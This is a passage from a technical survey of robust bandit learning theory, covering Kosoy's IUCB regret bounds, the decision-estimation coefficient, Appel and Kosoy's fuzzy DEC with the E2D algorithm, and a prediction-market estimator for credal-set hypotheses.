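Nature could also give high rewards for a long time and then low ones. Suppose B is true, and arm 1 averages 0.7 for 10,000 rounds and 0.2 after that. If the agent rejects A once its total reward is 200 below what A guaranteed, it does so after about 400 of the low-reward rounds. By then it has earned about 0.68 per round, which is more than the 0.5 that B guarantees, so it still has no regret on B.

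### Equations instead of inequalities

Intervals like those in A and B help explain the rule, but IUCB does not accept them when reward is the only feedback. In Kosoy's setting, an outcome is a list of numbers, and the agent observes all of them. A hypothesis, given by a parameter vector θ, imposes linear equations on the *expected* outcome of each arm. Nature may use any distribution whose mean satisfies these equations. The coefficients depend linearly on θ and continuously on the arm.

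One of Kosoy's examples is a city with three roads. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and the third road crosses both routes. The agent sets the traffic lights each day and wants to minimise waiting time. The hypotheses fix the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips. They leave open how residents divide their trips between the two destinations, which may depend on the weather, the films showing or the traffic lights themselves.

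Suppose the expected traffic is 0.2 on the third road and 0.8 for the beach and cinema together, and each light has a 60-second cycle. If drivers to both destinations face 20 seconds of red per cycle, Kosoy's formula gives an expected waiting cost of 8.0, however they divide their trips. If the beach route has 10 seconds of red and the cinema route has 30, the cost is 6.3 when everyone goes to the beach and 11.7 when everyone goes to the cinema, so the maximin choice is the equal setting.

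There are infinitely many possible light settings, and a small change in a setting can abruptly change where people drive. Methods for adversarial bandits require either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary regularly from arm to arm. IUCB requires only that the equations vary regularly.

When reward is the only feedback, an equation on the mean reward either fixes it exactly or has no effect, so "the mean is at least 0.6" is not an allowed hypothesis. Kosoy excludes inequalities because equations make the proof much easier. She also reports that simple classes of inequalities on expected reward often have poor regret bounds, because nature can use the slack to hide information.

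For example, let arms and hypotheses be unit vectors in 100 dimensions. If hypothesis θ fixes the mean reward of arm x at exactly the inner product x·θ, the agent can learn θ by trying 100 arms, each often enough to average out the noise. If θ only requires a mean of *at least* x·θ, nature can give a reward of 1/2 on every arm for which x·θ is at most 1/2. The maximin value is 1, which the agent gets by choosing x = θ. But the agent receives 1/2 and learns almost nothing until it tries an arm within 60 degrees of θ. Fewer than one direction in ten million is that close, and for a randomly chosen θ the agent needs more than nine million tries for an even chance of finding one.

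Richer feedback can restore such a guarantee. Suppose an arm has three outcomes, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the agent sees which one occurs. The equation "the probability of the third outcome is 0" guarantees a mean reward of at least 0.6. More generally, if that probability is θ, the mean lies between 0.6(1−θ) and 1−θ. Nature chooses how to divide the remaining probability between the two better outcomes, but the agent can estimate θ by counting how often the third outcome occurs.

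This is also why IUCB can learn from an adversary. Under the true hypothesis, the expected outcome satisfies the same linear equations every time the agent pulls a given arm. Nature may choose a different solution each time, but the average of these solutions also satisfies the equations. Any violation by the observed average is therefore due only to noise, and it shrinks as the agent pulls the arm more often. MERL's test of the true model relied on the same averaging.

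### The algorithm

Let Z be the dimension of the space of parameters and W the number of equations per arm. The algorithm also needs a number η, which sets how much noise it tolerates. It starts with all parameter vectors in the class and repeats these steps:

1. For each surviving θ, calculate its maximin value. Choose the θ with the highest one, and let x be the arm that secures it.
2. Pull x repeatedly, and keep the average outcome ȳ and the number of pulls τ.
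3. After each pull, find all parameter vectors whose equations for x fit ȳ exactly. Stop pulling when some surviving θ is at least 2(Z+1)η/√τ away from them.
4. Delete every θ that is more than η/√τ away from them. Return to step 1.

Steps 2 to 4 make up a *cycle*. At the end of each cycle, the agent shrinks the surviving set in one direction by a factor of at least 2(Z+1), which is 22 for ten dimensions. If no surviving θ is ever far enough from the data, the cycle does not end, and the agent keeps pulling the same arm.

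The agent stops as soon as it can exclude a substantial part of the set, whether or not that part includes its chosen hypothesis. If the chosen hypothesis remains in the set and still has the highest maximin value, the agent chooses it again.

### Where the square root comes from

Kosoy's main theorem bounds the expected regret of IUCB on every hypothesis in the class by

Õ( Z² · R · (1/S + 1) · W^(5/6) · √T + Z²C ).

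C is the range of the reward function, and R and S describe the geometry of the class. For finite sets of outcomes, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* has a version of the bound with √W in place of W^(5/6), up to a logarithmic factor. The journal version adds a bound that also grows like √T and holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof first shows that the agent probably never deletes the true hypothesis. After τ pulls, noise moves the average outcome away from the solutions of the true equations by about W^(5/6)/√τ, up to logarithmic factors. The resulting error in parameter space is at most R times as large. So if η is a little larger than R·W^(5/6), the true θ stays within η/√τ of the parameters that fit the data.

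Now consider the regret within one cycle. Let the *gap* be the distance from the average outcome to the nearest expected outcome that the chosen hypothesis allows. Kosoy assumes that the reward is convex in the outcome and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Convexity means that the average reward is at least the reward of the average outcome. Therefore

average reward ≥ r(x, ȳ) ≥ v(chosen θ) − gap ≥ v(true θ) − gap.

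The last step uses optimism, because the true θ is still in the set and so its maximin value can't be higher than that of the chosen θ. The step before it uses pessimism, because v(chosen θ) is a lower bound on the reward of every outcome the hypothesis allows, including the one nearest to ȳ, and the step would fail if v were a best-case value.

Until the last pull of a cycle, every surviving θ, including the chosen one, is within 2(Z+1)η/√τ of the parameters that fit the data. The gap is then at most a constant times (1/S + 1)·Zη/√τ. Over τ pulls, the regret of the cycle is at most a constant times (1/S + 1)·Zη·√τ, so longer cycles have a larger bound on total regret but a smaller one per round.

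The last step is to count the cycles. Each cycle cuts the volume of the surviving set's convex hull by at least a constant fraction. A convex set with a very small volume must be very thin in some direction. Once the hull is thin enough, the remaining uncertainty in that direction no longer matters, and the argument continues with one fewer dimension. This can happen at most Z times, and about Z² cycles matter in total, up to logarithmic factors.

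If M cycles share T rounds, the sum of the square roots of their lengths is at most √(MT), with equality when the cycles are equally long. Since M is of order Z², this bound is of order Z√T. Multiplying it by (1/S + 1)·Zη and substituting the value of η gives the main term of the theorem.

The bound does not depend on the number of arms. IUCB only pulls arms that are optimal under some hypothesis, so a class with few parameters leaves few arms to consider, even if the full set of arms is infinite. The number of hypotheses is also infinite, but the bound depends on their dimension rather than their number.

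### What R and S measure

S is a *sine*. The solutions of a hypothesis's equations form a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, and only part of it lies within the set of possible outcomes. Each point on the surface but outside the set has a ratio, which is its distance to the whole set divided by its distance to the part of the set on the surface. S is the smallest of these ratios over all such points, arms and hypotheses. It is close to zero if some surface meets the edge of the set at a very shallow angle.

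Suppose outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. For a certain arm, each hypothesis fixes the height h of the expected outcome. Nature can place it anywhere on the horizontal chord at that height, and the worst place is the left end, where the reward is −√(1−h²). In this example, the sine is √(1−h²).

| Height h | Guaranteed reward | Sine |
|---|---|---|
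| 0.57 | −0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.98 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

An error of 0.03 in the height changes the guarantee by about 0.02 in the upper two rows and by 0.11 in the lower two. Near the top of the disc, the agent can know the hypothesis almost exactly and still misjudge the arm's guarantee. At h = 1, the line touches the disc at a single point, so the sine is zero and the bound becomes infinite.

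Many natural hypotheses have a large sine. If outcomes come from a finite set and a hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, the sine is 1, as it is for the probability of the third outcome in the earlier example. The sine is also 1 if the hypothesis fixes one conditional probability, such as the chance of a delay given rain. If it fixes the probabilities of k events, any combination of which can occur, the sine is at least 1/k.

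R describes the step from observations to parameters, and S describes the next step, from parameters to guarantees. Specifically, R limits how far an error in the average outcome can move the agent's estimate of θ. With one equation per arm and as many parameters as coefficients, suitable rescaling makes R at most the largest *condition number* of any arm. An arm's condition number is the ratio between the largest and smallest effects that a parameter change of a given size can have on its equation. If the equation responds ten times as strongly to one parameter as to another, the condition number is at least 10, and the agent needs more precise data to learn the weaker parameter.

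Kosoy calculates these quantities for a doctor who chooses doses of several drugs each month for a patient with symptoms A, B and C. The probability of A depends on the doses and one unknown number. The probability of C depends on the doses and on which of A and B are present, with a separate unknown number for each of the four combinations. Symptom B is unpredictable, so the hypotheses place no restriction on it. The table compares this hypothesis class with ordinary linear bandits, in which the expected reward is the inner product of an arm and an unknown vector with D entries.

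| | Linear bandit | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Z | D | 10 |
| W | 1 | 5 |
| R | at most 2 | at most 12 |
| S | 1 | 1 |

Z is 10 for the patient because each of the five unknown numbers takes two coefficients when written as a linear equation. The product Z²·R·W^(5/6)/S is then about 4,600. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, 4,600√T is less than T only after about 21 million months. Regret can't exceed T when rewards are between 0 and 1, so the theorem is of no practical use to this doctor. It is valuable because it shows that, for large T, quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the bound, even though nature controls symptom B throughout.

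### Lower bounds and open gaps

Linear bandits show that the power of Z is too high in at least one case. IUCB's bound for them is Õ(D²√T), while earlier work had already achieved Õ(D√T), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features, IUCB's bound is 100 times too large. (Appel and Kosoy later improved the dependence on Z.)

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* gives examples whose lower bounds rule out any power-law upper bound that omits either R or S, so these parameters are not just products of the proof. Regret in ordinary linear bandits, by contrast, can be bounded in terms of D and T alone. With robust models, two classes with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn.

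Kosoy leaves open whether W has to appear, and says that a large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds in the exponents of the other parameters. Her analysis also ignores computing time. Step 1 of the algorithm requires finding the best hypothesis in a continuous set, where the value of each hypothesis is the solution of a maximin problem, and she does not show when this is feasible.

In this setting, the same arms and equations apply in every round, whatever the agent did before. Kosoy suggests extending it to MDPs whose transitions have credal sets instead of probabilities. She notes that a 2021 result by Tian and colleagues on two-player games with states can already be read this way. Their regret bound grows like T^(2/3) over T episodes and increases with the number of actions, which must be finite. IUCB has a better rate and allows infinitely many arms, but it doesn't cover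 choices whose effects last beyond the current round.

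## 2025: general regret bounds for robust online decision-making

Kosoy's bound for bandits and Tian and colleagues' bound for games with states were proved separately, for different algorithms. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy derived a regret bound for any class of robust models. Their theorem covers both kinds of problem, because a whole episode in an MDP can be treated as one round in which the action is a complete policy for the episode.

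The bound depends on how hard the class is to explore. Appel and Kosoy measure this difficulty with a new version of the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC). *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the DEC for ordinary models, which give each action a single distribution over outcomes. Until then, theorists had mostly worked out the best possible regret for one type of problem at a time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the DEC sets a lower limit on the regret of every algorithm and can be used to decide how much an algorithm should explore.

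### How much data it takes to tell two models apart

The DEC uses the *Hellinger distance* D between two distributions p and q. Its square is

D²(p, q) = 1 − Σ √(p(o)·q(o)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcome in common. (Foster and colleagues use a version twice as large, which changes only constants.)

D² is about 0.005 for two coins with chances of heads of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.00005 for chances of 0.5 and 0.51. An agent needs roughly 1/D² tosses to tell two coins apart with fair reliability, so about 200 for the first pair and 20,000 for the second. D² is also about 0.005 for a coin that always lands heads and one that lands heads 99% of the time. Their chances of heads differ by only 0.01, but they are as easy to tell apart as the first pair because a single tails rules out the coin that always lands heads.

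### The classical coefficient

Suppose an agent has a class H of ordinary models and a current guess M̄, which may be a blend of several models. Let f^M(a) be the expected reward of action a under model M. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, define the *constrained* DEC as

dec_ε(H, M̄) = min over p of max over M of { max f^M − E_p[f^M(a)] : E_p[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε² }.

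The DEC for a given guess is the value of a game. The agent chooses a distribution p over actions. An opponent then chooses a model M that is hard to distinguish from the guess when actions are drawn from p, and wins the regret that the agent would have if M were true. The DEC of the whole class is the largest value of this game over all guesses.

The restriction on the opponent separates temporary losses from lasting ones. If M and the guess make clearly different predictions about the actions the agent takes, the outcomes will soon provide evidence against one of them, and the agent can correct its guess or discard M. But if their predictions are nearly the same, the agent may never find out that M is true, and any regret on M can continue for all T rounds. A good distribution p therefore keeps the agent's loss small on every model it can't distinguish from its guess. With T rounds of data,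 these are roughly the models with an expected D² below 1/T, so the relevant ε is about 1/√T.

In the earlier example, two options have average rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, and a third gives no reward but reveals which of them is better. With 1,000 rounds, ε² is 0.001. The agent guesses that the first option is better, while in the rival model the second is better. The two models' predictions for either option are only 0.00005 apart. If the agent never takes the third option, the opponent may choose either model, and the agent can do no better than to take each of the first two options half the time and lose 0.005 per round. If it takes the third option with probability 0.001, the rival's expected distance rises just above the limit. The agent then loses only 0.001 × 0.51, or about 0.0005 per round. Over 1,000 rounds this comes to about 0.5, the reward lost by taking the third option once.

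### A bandit with A arms

If each of A arms gives a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, and H contains every combination of probabilities, the DEC is of order ε√A.

It can't be much smaller, as the following example shows. Suppose the agent guesses that every arm gives a reward with probability 1/2. Whatever distribution it chooses, it pulls some arm k with probability at most 1/A. The opponent chooses the model in which arm k gives a reward with probability 1/2 + Δ and the others do so with probability 1/2. D² is then about Δ²/2 for arm k and 0 for the others, so its expected value is at most about Δ²/(2A), which is within the limit if Δ = ε√(2A). The agent rarely pulls arm k, so it loses almost Δ per round, or about 1.4ε√A when there are many arms.

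With the same guess, the agent can keep its loss close to this level by pulling all arms equally often. Each arm then contributes a share of 1/A to the expected D², so no arm of a permitted model can have a D² above Aε². The best arm's average is therefore at most ε√(2A) above 1/2. (The other arms may be slightly worse than guessed, which adds at most 1.4ε.)

If the guess favours some arms, equal probabilities would waste reward. Foster and colleagues therefore use *inverse gap weighting*. The agent pulls arm a with probability

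p(a) = 1/(λ + 2γ·gap(a)),

where gap(a) is the amount by which the guess rates the arm below the best one, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger γ means less exploration. If the guess rates three arms at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and γ is 50, the probabilities are about 89%, 9% and 2%. By the agent's own estimate, exploring the two worse arms costs about 0.02 per round.

Foster and colleagues prove that under this rule the regret on any model is at most A/γ plus γ times the expected squared error of the guess about mean rewards. Choosing the best γ for a given ε gives a bound of order ε√A for every guess. For 100 arms and a million rounds, ε is 0.001 and ε√A is 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total. This total equals √(AT), the best possible rate up to constants.

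### What the classical theory leaves open

For ordinary models, the 2023 paper proves that every algorithm has regret of at least about T times the DEC at ε near 1/√T on some model in the class. It also gives an algorithm whose regret on a class of N models is at most about T times the DEC at ε near √(log N / T). Both bounds ignore logarithmic factors.

In the lower bound, the limit on the opponent guarantees that some pair of models is too similar for the algorithm to tell apart reliably in T rounds. If no action is good in both, the algorithm must do badly in one of them. The original DEC of 2021, now called the *offset* DEC, subtracted a penalty of γD² from the regret instead of imposing a limit. Its lower bound could use only models whose rewards were close to those of the guess, which made it arbitrarily weak for some classes. Foster and colleagues removed this weakness by replacing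 the penalty with a limit.

The remaining difference, between 1/√T and √(log N / T), comes from estimation. The lower bound includes only the regret from exploring, while the upper bound also includes the regret from working out which of the N models is true. In a linear bandit with d features, the DEC gives a lower bound of √(dT), but the best possible regret is of order d√T. With 100 features, the lower bound is therefore about ten times too low.

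### Three changes for robust models

The classical theory assumes realizability. Some earlier work relaxed this assumption by adding a term to the regret bound proportional to T and to the distance between the environment and the nearest model. Appel and Kosoy object that this approach typically requires the model to be a good approximation in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail in some states. Their hypotheses can instead leave open whatever can't be predicted. In their example of a self-driving car, physical laws and common habits partly predict how other cars move, but not what each driver will do or what will come into range of the car's sensors.

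To adapt the DEC to such hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy changed the distance, the regret and the limit on the opponent.

They measure distance in one direction, from the guess to the hypothesis. For credal sets Ψ and Φ,

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

This distance is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. Suppose the agent guesses that a coin lands heads 65% of the time, and a hypothesis allows any chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7. The distance from the guess to the hypothesis is zero because the hypothesis allows a 0.65 chance, so no run of tosses from such a coin can refute it. In the opposite direction, D² is about 0.03, because the hypothesis also allows a 0.4 chance, which is far from the guess. If the distance counted both directions, the hypothesis would be classed as easy to distinguish from the guess, and the DEC would leave out regret on a hypothesis that the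 agent may never be able to reject.

They also calculate the agent's reward from its guess instead of from the hypothesis, so the regret term becomes

max f^M − E_p[f^M̄(a)],

where f^M(a) is now the worst-case expected reward of action a under M. With an ordinary model, f^M(a) is what the agent would actually receive on average if M were true. With a robust model, it is only the least the agent could receive. In the earlier choice between a ticket on heads and a sure payment of 0.5, the old regret term would charge the agent 0.1 for buying the ticket, which guarantees only 0.4. But if the coin lands heads 65% of the time, the ticket earns 0.15 more per round than the sure payment. The new term gives the agent credit for this, provided the guess is right about the reward.

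Finally, they soften the limit on the opponent. The 2023 algorithm did not carry over well to robust models, mainly because Appel and Kosoy could show no regret guarantee for hypotheses beyond the limit. In their *fuzzy* DEC, the opponent doesn't choose a single hypothesis but gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Such a weighting μ is a *sub-probability distribution*. The definition is

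dec^f_ε(H, M̄) = min over p of max over μ of { E[max f^M − f^M̄(a)] : E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε² },

where both expectations weight hypotheses by μ and actions by p. If the expected D² of a hypothesis is 2ε², the opponent can still give it a weight of 1/2, which counts half of its regret. The full regret on that hypothesis is therefore at most twice the fuzzy DEC. In general, if p is the agent's best choice,

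regret on M ≤ max(1, D²/ε²) · dec^f_ε(H, M̄),

where D² is the expected squared distance from the guess to M. A hypothesis farther from the guess may have more regret, but only in proportion to the evidence that the agent is gathering about it.

Appel and Kosoy show that the fuzzy DEC is the offset DEC with the best possible penalty. For a compact class,

dec^f_ε(H, M̄) = min over γ of ( max(dec^o_γ(H, M̄), 0) + γε² ),

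where dec^o_γ is the offset DEC with penalty γ. This makes it easy to calculate for A arms. Inverse gap weighting keeps the offset DEC at or below A/γ, and the minimum of A/γ + γε² is 2ε√A.

The same bound holds even if H contains every robust model on the A arms. The proof for ordinary models uses only a limit on how far an arm's reward under M can exceed the agent's guess. For a robust model, the guaranteed reward exceeds the guess by at most √2 times the one-sided distance, so the same proof works. With few arms, vague hypotheses are therefore no harder to explore than exact ones. The example with unit vectors in 100 dimensions was hard because it has an enormous number of arms, which makes a bound of 2ε√A useless.

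Appel and Kosoy show that allowing a guess to be a credal set never makes the worst case worse. For each action, one can replace the set with the distribution in it with the lowest expected reward. The regret term stays the same and no distance increases, so the opponent has at least as many options as before. An upper bound therefore only has to consider guesses that give a single distribution for each action.

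### From estimates to decisions

The *estimations-to-decisions* algorithm (E2D) of Foster and colleagues separates prediction from choice. An estimator supplies a guess, and the DEC determines how to act on it. In Appel and Kosoy's version, the agent starts with the whole class and does the following in each round t:

1. Obtain the current guess M̂ₜ from the estimator.
2. Find the distribution pₜ that attains the minimum in the fuzzy DEC for this guess and the surviving hypotheses.
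3. Draw an action from pₜ and observe the outcome.
4. For each hypothesis M, add up the expected squared distances from the guesses to M over all rounds so far. Keep only the hypotheses whose total is at most β.

Step 4 resembles the deletion rule of BayesExp, which also adds up squared distances between predictions. Unlike Kosoy's earlier algorithm, E2D doesn't commit to the hypothesis with the highest maximin value. It may randomise over actions, and may take an action that is poor under every hypothesis if it provides enough information.

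The limit β is the estimator's *inaccuracy bound*. If M is any hypothesis in the class and the environment is consistent with M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σₜ E[ D²(M̂ₜ(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ β.

This must hold however the agent chooses its actions. The estimator also has an *optimism bound* α, which limits how much it overestimates the agent's reward in total. With probability at least 1 − δ,

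Σₜ E[ f^M̂ₜ(a) − f^θₜ(a) ] ≤ α,

where θₜ is the environment's actual behaviour in round t.

Appel and Kosoy's main upper bound (Theorem 1) is that the regret of E2D on every hypothesis in the class is at most

2T · dec^f_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

The proof takes only a few steps. Split the regret in each round into two parts:

max f^M − f^θₜ(a) = ( max f^M − f^M̂ₜ(a) ) + ( f^M̂ₜ(a) − f^θₜ(a) ).

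The second part adds up to at most α. By the inequality for distant hypotheses, the first part is on average at most (1 + Dₜ²/ε²) times the DEC, where Dₜ² is the expected squared distance in round t. The sum of these distances is at most β, so over T rounds the first part adds up to at most

(T + β/ε²) · dec^f_ε(H) = 2T · dec^f_ε(H),

because β/ε² = T. Each of the two bounds fails with a probability of at most δ, and a failure costs at most T, which gives the term 2Tδ.

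The proof needs the softer limit because the guess may be far from the true hypothesis in some rounds, and the constrained DEC does not bound the regret in those rounds. With the fuzzy DEC, each such round uses up some of β, and the regret it can cause is proportional to the amount used.

For a bandit with 10 arms, 1,000 robust hypotheses, a million rounds, and δ equal to one in a million, Appel and Kosoy's estimator has a β of about 21 and an α of about 6,900, so ε is 0.0046 and the DEC is at most 0.029. The regret bound is then about 65,000, or 6.5% of the largest possible reward. About nine tenths of it comes from the DEC term.

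The algorithm requires the horizon T in advance. A standard method removes this requirement by restarting the algorithm with a doubled horizon whenever the current horizon ends.

### Why accuracy is not enough

With ordinary models, an accurate estimator can't be too optimistic. The true model fixes the expected reward of each action, so a guess with a small D² from that model also predicts nearly the right reward. The total overestimate is at most √(2Tβ). Accuracy doesn't limit optimism in this way for robust models. Appel and Kosoy give an example in which a true hypothesis says that an arm returns at least 0.7, and the arm reliably returns 0.8, but the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The hypothesis allows 0.9, so the estimator's inaccuracy is zero. But it overestimates the reward by 0.1 per round, so its optimism bound can't be below 0.1T.

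This can mislead the agent. Suppose that under the same hypothesis, a second arm returns at least 0.85, so the benchmark is 0.85 per round. An agent that pulls the first arm expects 0.9 and appears to beat the benchmark, but it receives 0.8 and falls 0.05 short of the benchmark in every round. The estimates never move away from the true hypothesis, so the inaccuracy bound can't reveal the mistake.

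If an estimator predicts the average of past outcomes, nature can choose outcomes that make it overestimate the reward. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 in the first half of T rounds and 0 in the second half. The average falls from 1 at the midpoint to 1/2 at the end, so the estimator overestimates the reward by about 0.35T in total over the second half. An estimator for robust models therefore has to correct for optimism separately, and Appel and Kosoy's estimator does this with a mechanism modelled on a prediction market.

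### A weaker lower bound

Appel and Kosoy's lower bound applies if the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than ε^p for some p between 0 and 1. Every algorithm then has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

T · dec^f_r(H), with r = (T ln T)^(−1/(2(1−p))).

The classical lower bound evaluates the DEC at a radius of about 1/√T, whereas this one uses the smaller radius r. The DEC shrinks with the radius, so this bound is lower. The table compares it with the upper bound, ignoring constants, logarithms and the estimation term.

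| Order of the fuzzy DEC | Upper bound | For T = 1,000,000 | Lower bound | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | does not apply | – |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| ε^(1/10) | T^(19/20) | 501,000 | T^(17/18) | 464,000 |

For ordinary models with a DEC of the same order, the lower bound has the same exponent as the upper bound in every row.

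The proof needs the smaller radius to control an error term. It starts from the guess for which the DEC is highest. For each hypothesis M, nature can choose the environment that is consistent with M and closest to that guess. An algorithm will behave in this environment almost as it would if the guess were true. If it behaved exactly that way, its regret per round would be about equal to the DEC. But small differences accumulate over T rounds, so the proof has to subtract an error of about r√(T ln T) per round. At r = 1/√T, this error is larger than the regret, so the radius has to shrink until the error is smaller than the DEC. This happens when r is about 1/T if the DEC is of order r^(1/2), but it never happens if the DEC is of order r, because the error and the DEC then shrink at the same rate.

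The classical proof can tolerate a larger error because it only has to show that the algorithm confuses two models with some fixed probability. Regret against the best action is never negative, so gains in other cases can't offset the loss when the algorithm confuses the models. Under robust models, the agent can earn more than the maximin value, so gains may cancel losses. This probably explains at least part of the gap.

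The lower bound is weakest for the classes that theorists have studied most. According to Foster and colleagues, the classical DEC is typically of order ε for those classes, and the robust lower bound doesn't apply when the DEC is of that order. If the DEC is of order ε^(2/3), the bound applies but doesn't grow with T, while the upper bound is T^(2/3). Showing that √T is the best possible rate for a particular class of robust models requires a separate argument.

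### Which classes are learnable at a power-law rate

Although the bounds aren't tight, Appel and Kosoy use them to separate classes with good regret from the rest. A class is *power-law learnable* if some algorithm, which may depend on T, has worst-case regret of order T^q for some q below 1.

Suppose the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as ε^p for some p above 0. Suppose also that there is an estimator for which β grows no faster than T^s and α no faster than T^r, with s and r below 1, when δ is T^(−q) for some q above 0. Substituting these rates into the upper bound gives a regret of order

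T^max( 1 − p(1−s)/2, r, 1−q ).

All three exponents are below 1, so the class is power-law learnable. If the DEC is of order ε^(1/2), α and Tδ are of order √T, and β grows only logarithmically, the regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. If β instead grows like √T, the exponent rises to 7/8.

Conversely, suppose the DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, as 1/log(1/ε) does. Then the lower bound applies for every p, however small, and its exponent is at least about 1 − p/(2(1−p)), which approaches 1 as p goes to zero. For example, taking p = 0.019 shows that regret grows faster than T^0.99. No algorithm can have regret of order T^q for any q below 1, so the class isn't power-law learnable.

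This works because the upper and lower exponents converge as the DEC shrinks more slowly. They are 0.25 apart for ε^(1/2) but less than 0.01 apart for ε^(1/10). The bounds are therefore good enough to tell whether an exponent below 1 is possible, even when they are too far apart to say which exponent is best. (The two conditions on the DEC don't quite cover every case. A DEC that alternates between fast and slow decline as ε shrinks can fail both.)

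The condition on estimation matters too, because a class can have a very small DEC and still be impossible to learn. An example is a game played with a deck so large that the same card never comes up twice. Every card is red or black on its hidden side, and each hypothesis assigns a colour to every card. In each round, the agent sees a card, bets on its colour, earns 1 if it is right, and learns the colour either way. The agent never has to give up reward for information, and the fuzzy DEC is at most 2ε². But past colours don't help the agent predict the colour of a new card, so for some hypothesis it will be wrong in at least half of the rounds on average, and its regret will be at least T/2. This doesn't contradict the upper bound, because every estimator for this class has a β that grows in proportion to T.

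A small DEC therefore guarantees learnability only if the class is also easy enough to estimate. If the DEC shrinks too slowly, the class is not learnable, however easy it is to estimate.

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) require regret of at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T^(1−c), for some fixed c above 0. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would allow some exponential-time algorithms to count as efficient. Such an algorithm can postpone its long calculations until there have been so many rounds that its running time is polynomial in the amount of data, and its regret may still grow more slowly than T.

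### When nature may change the model

Robust models are one way to let an environment change from round to round. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues had studied another in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, where nature can choose a different ordinary model from the class in every round and the agent is compared with the best fixed action in hindsight. They show that the regret depends on the DEC of the class's *convex hull*, which contains all mixtures of its models. The convex hull matters because nature can draw a model at random in each round, and to the agent this looks the same as a single mixed model that may not be in the class.

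A mixture of bandits with A arms is another bandit of the same kind, so mixtures add nothing new there. They make a very large difference for MDPs. A mixture of MDPs is an environment that draws an MDP at the start of each episode without revealing it to the agent, which has only that episode to identify it. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the DEC grows only polynomially in S, A and H for a single fixed MDP, but the DEC of the convex hull is at least of the order of A^min(S,H), which is about a million for 2 actions, 20 states and 20 steps.

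Appel and Kosoy avoid this exponential dependence by using maximin regret. Credal sets are convex, so any mixture of distributions from a set is already in that set. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the best fixed policy in hindsight may earn far more than the maximin value.

Later work on ordinary models studies environments that are only partly adversarial. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025) considers MDPs whose transitions stay fixed while nature chooses the rewards. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) studies the same setting, on the grounds that bounds for fully adversarial MDPs are often vacuous. A common way to make estimation easier is to estimate only the values of policies instead of a complete model, but this can discard information the agent needs for good decisions. The second paper describes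 the gap between upper and lower bounds as "largely unsolved" even for ordinary models.

Kosoy and Pathak determine how regret depends on T, up to logarithmic factors, for one class of robust models. In these *linear robust bandits*, a special case of Kosoy's earlier setting, arms and outcomes are points in balls and the reward is linear. The class includes ordinary linear bandits, so the known lower bound of order √T for ordinary linear bandits also applies to it. Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, with a regret of Õ(√T).

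Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm runs in polynomial time, whereas Appel and Kosoy don't address the computing time of E2D. In every round, E2D must solve a minimax problem over all distributions on actions and all weightings of the surviving hypotheses. When a round is an episode, the actions are whole policies, and there can be vastly many. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of their class are NP-hard, so even a modest extension is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm.

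## 2025–2026: estimation with credal sets, and bounds for particular classes

The regret bound for E2D depends on its estimator, which has to be accurate without overestimating the agent's reward. Appel and Kosoy construct such an estimator, the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE), for any finite class of robust models with finitely many outcomes.

With ordinary models, an agent can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the observed outcome. A credal set assigns an outcome a range of probabilities, so there is no single probability to multiply by. RUE replaces Bayes' rule with a prediction market.

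### A market with one bettor per hypothesis

Each hypothesis has a bettor that owns part of a fixed total wealth of 1. Before each round, the market sets a price for every outcome of every action. The prices for each action form a probability distribution, which is the estimator's guess. A bettor bets against the prices whenever they lie outside its hypothesis's credal set. If a hypothesis is true, the prices can't stay far from its credal set for long, because its bettor would keep winning until it owned more than the total wealth, which is impossible.

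Another bettor, the pessimist, always bets that the reward will be lower than the prices imply, which keeps the estimator from being too optimistic.

For a given action a, let ζ(M) be the wealth of the bettor for hypothesis M, and let κ = √(ln 2 / T) be the size of the pessimist's bets. RUE chooses the price distribution μ that minimises

Σ ζ(M) · 2D²(μ → M(a)) + ζ(pessimist) · κ · E_μ[r],

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. The first part draws the prices towards the credal sets of the wealthier bettors, and the second part draws them towards outcomes with low rewards.

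Let μ_M be the distribution in M(a) closest to the prices. After the outcome o, RUE multiplies the wealth of M's bettor by

√(μ_M(o)/μ(o)) + D²(μ → M(a)),

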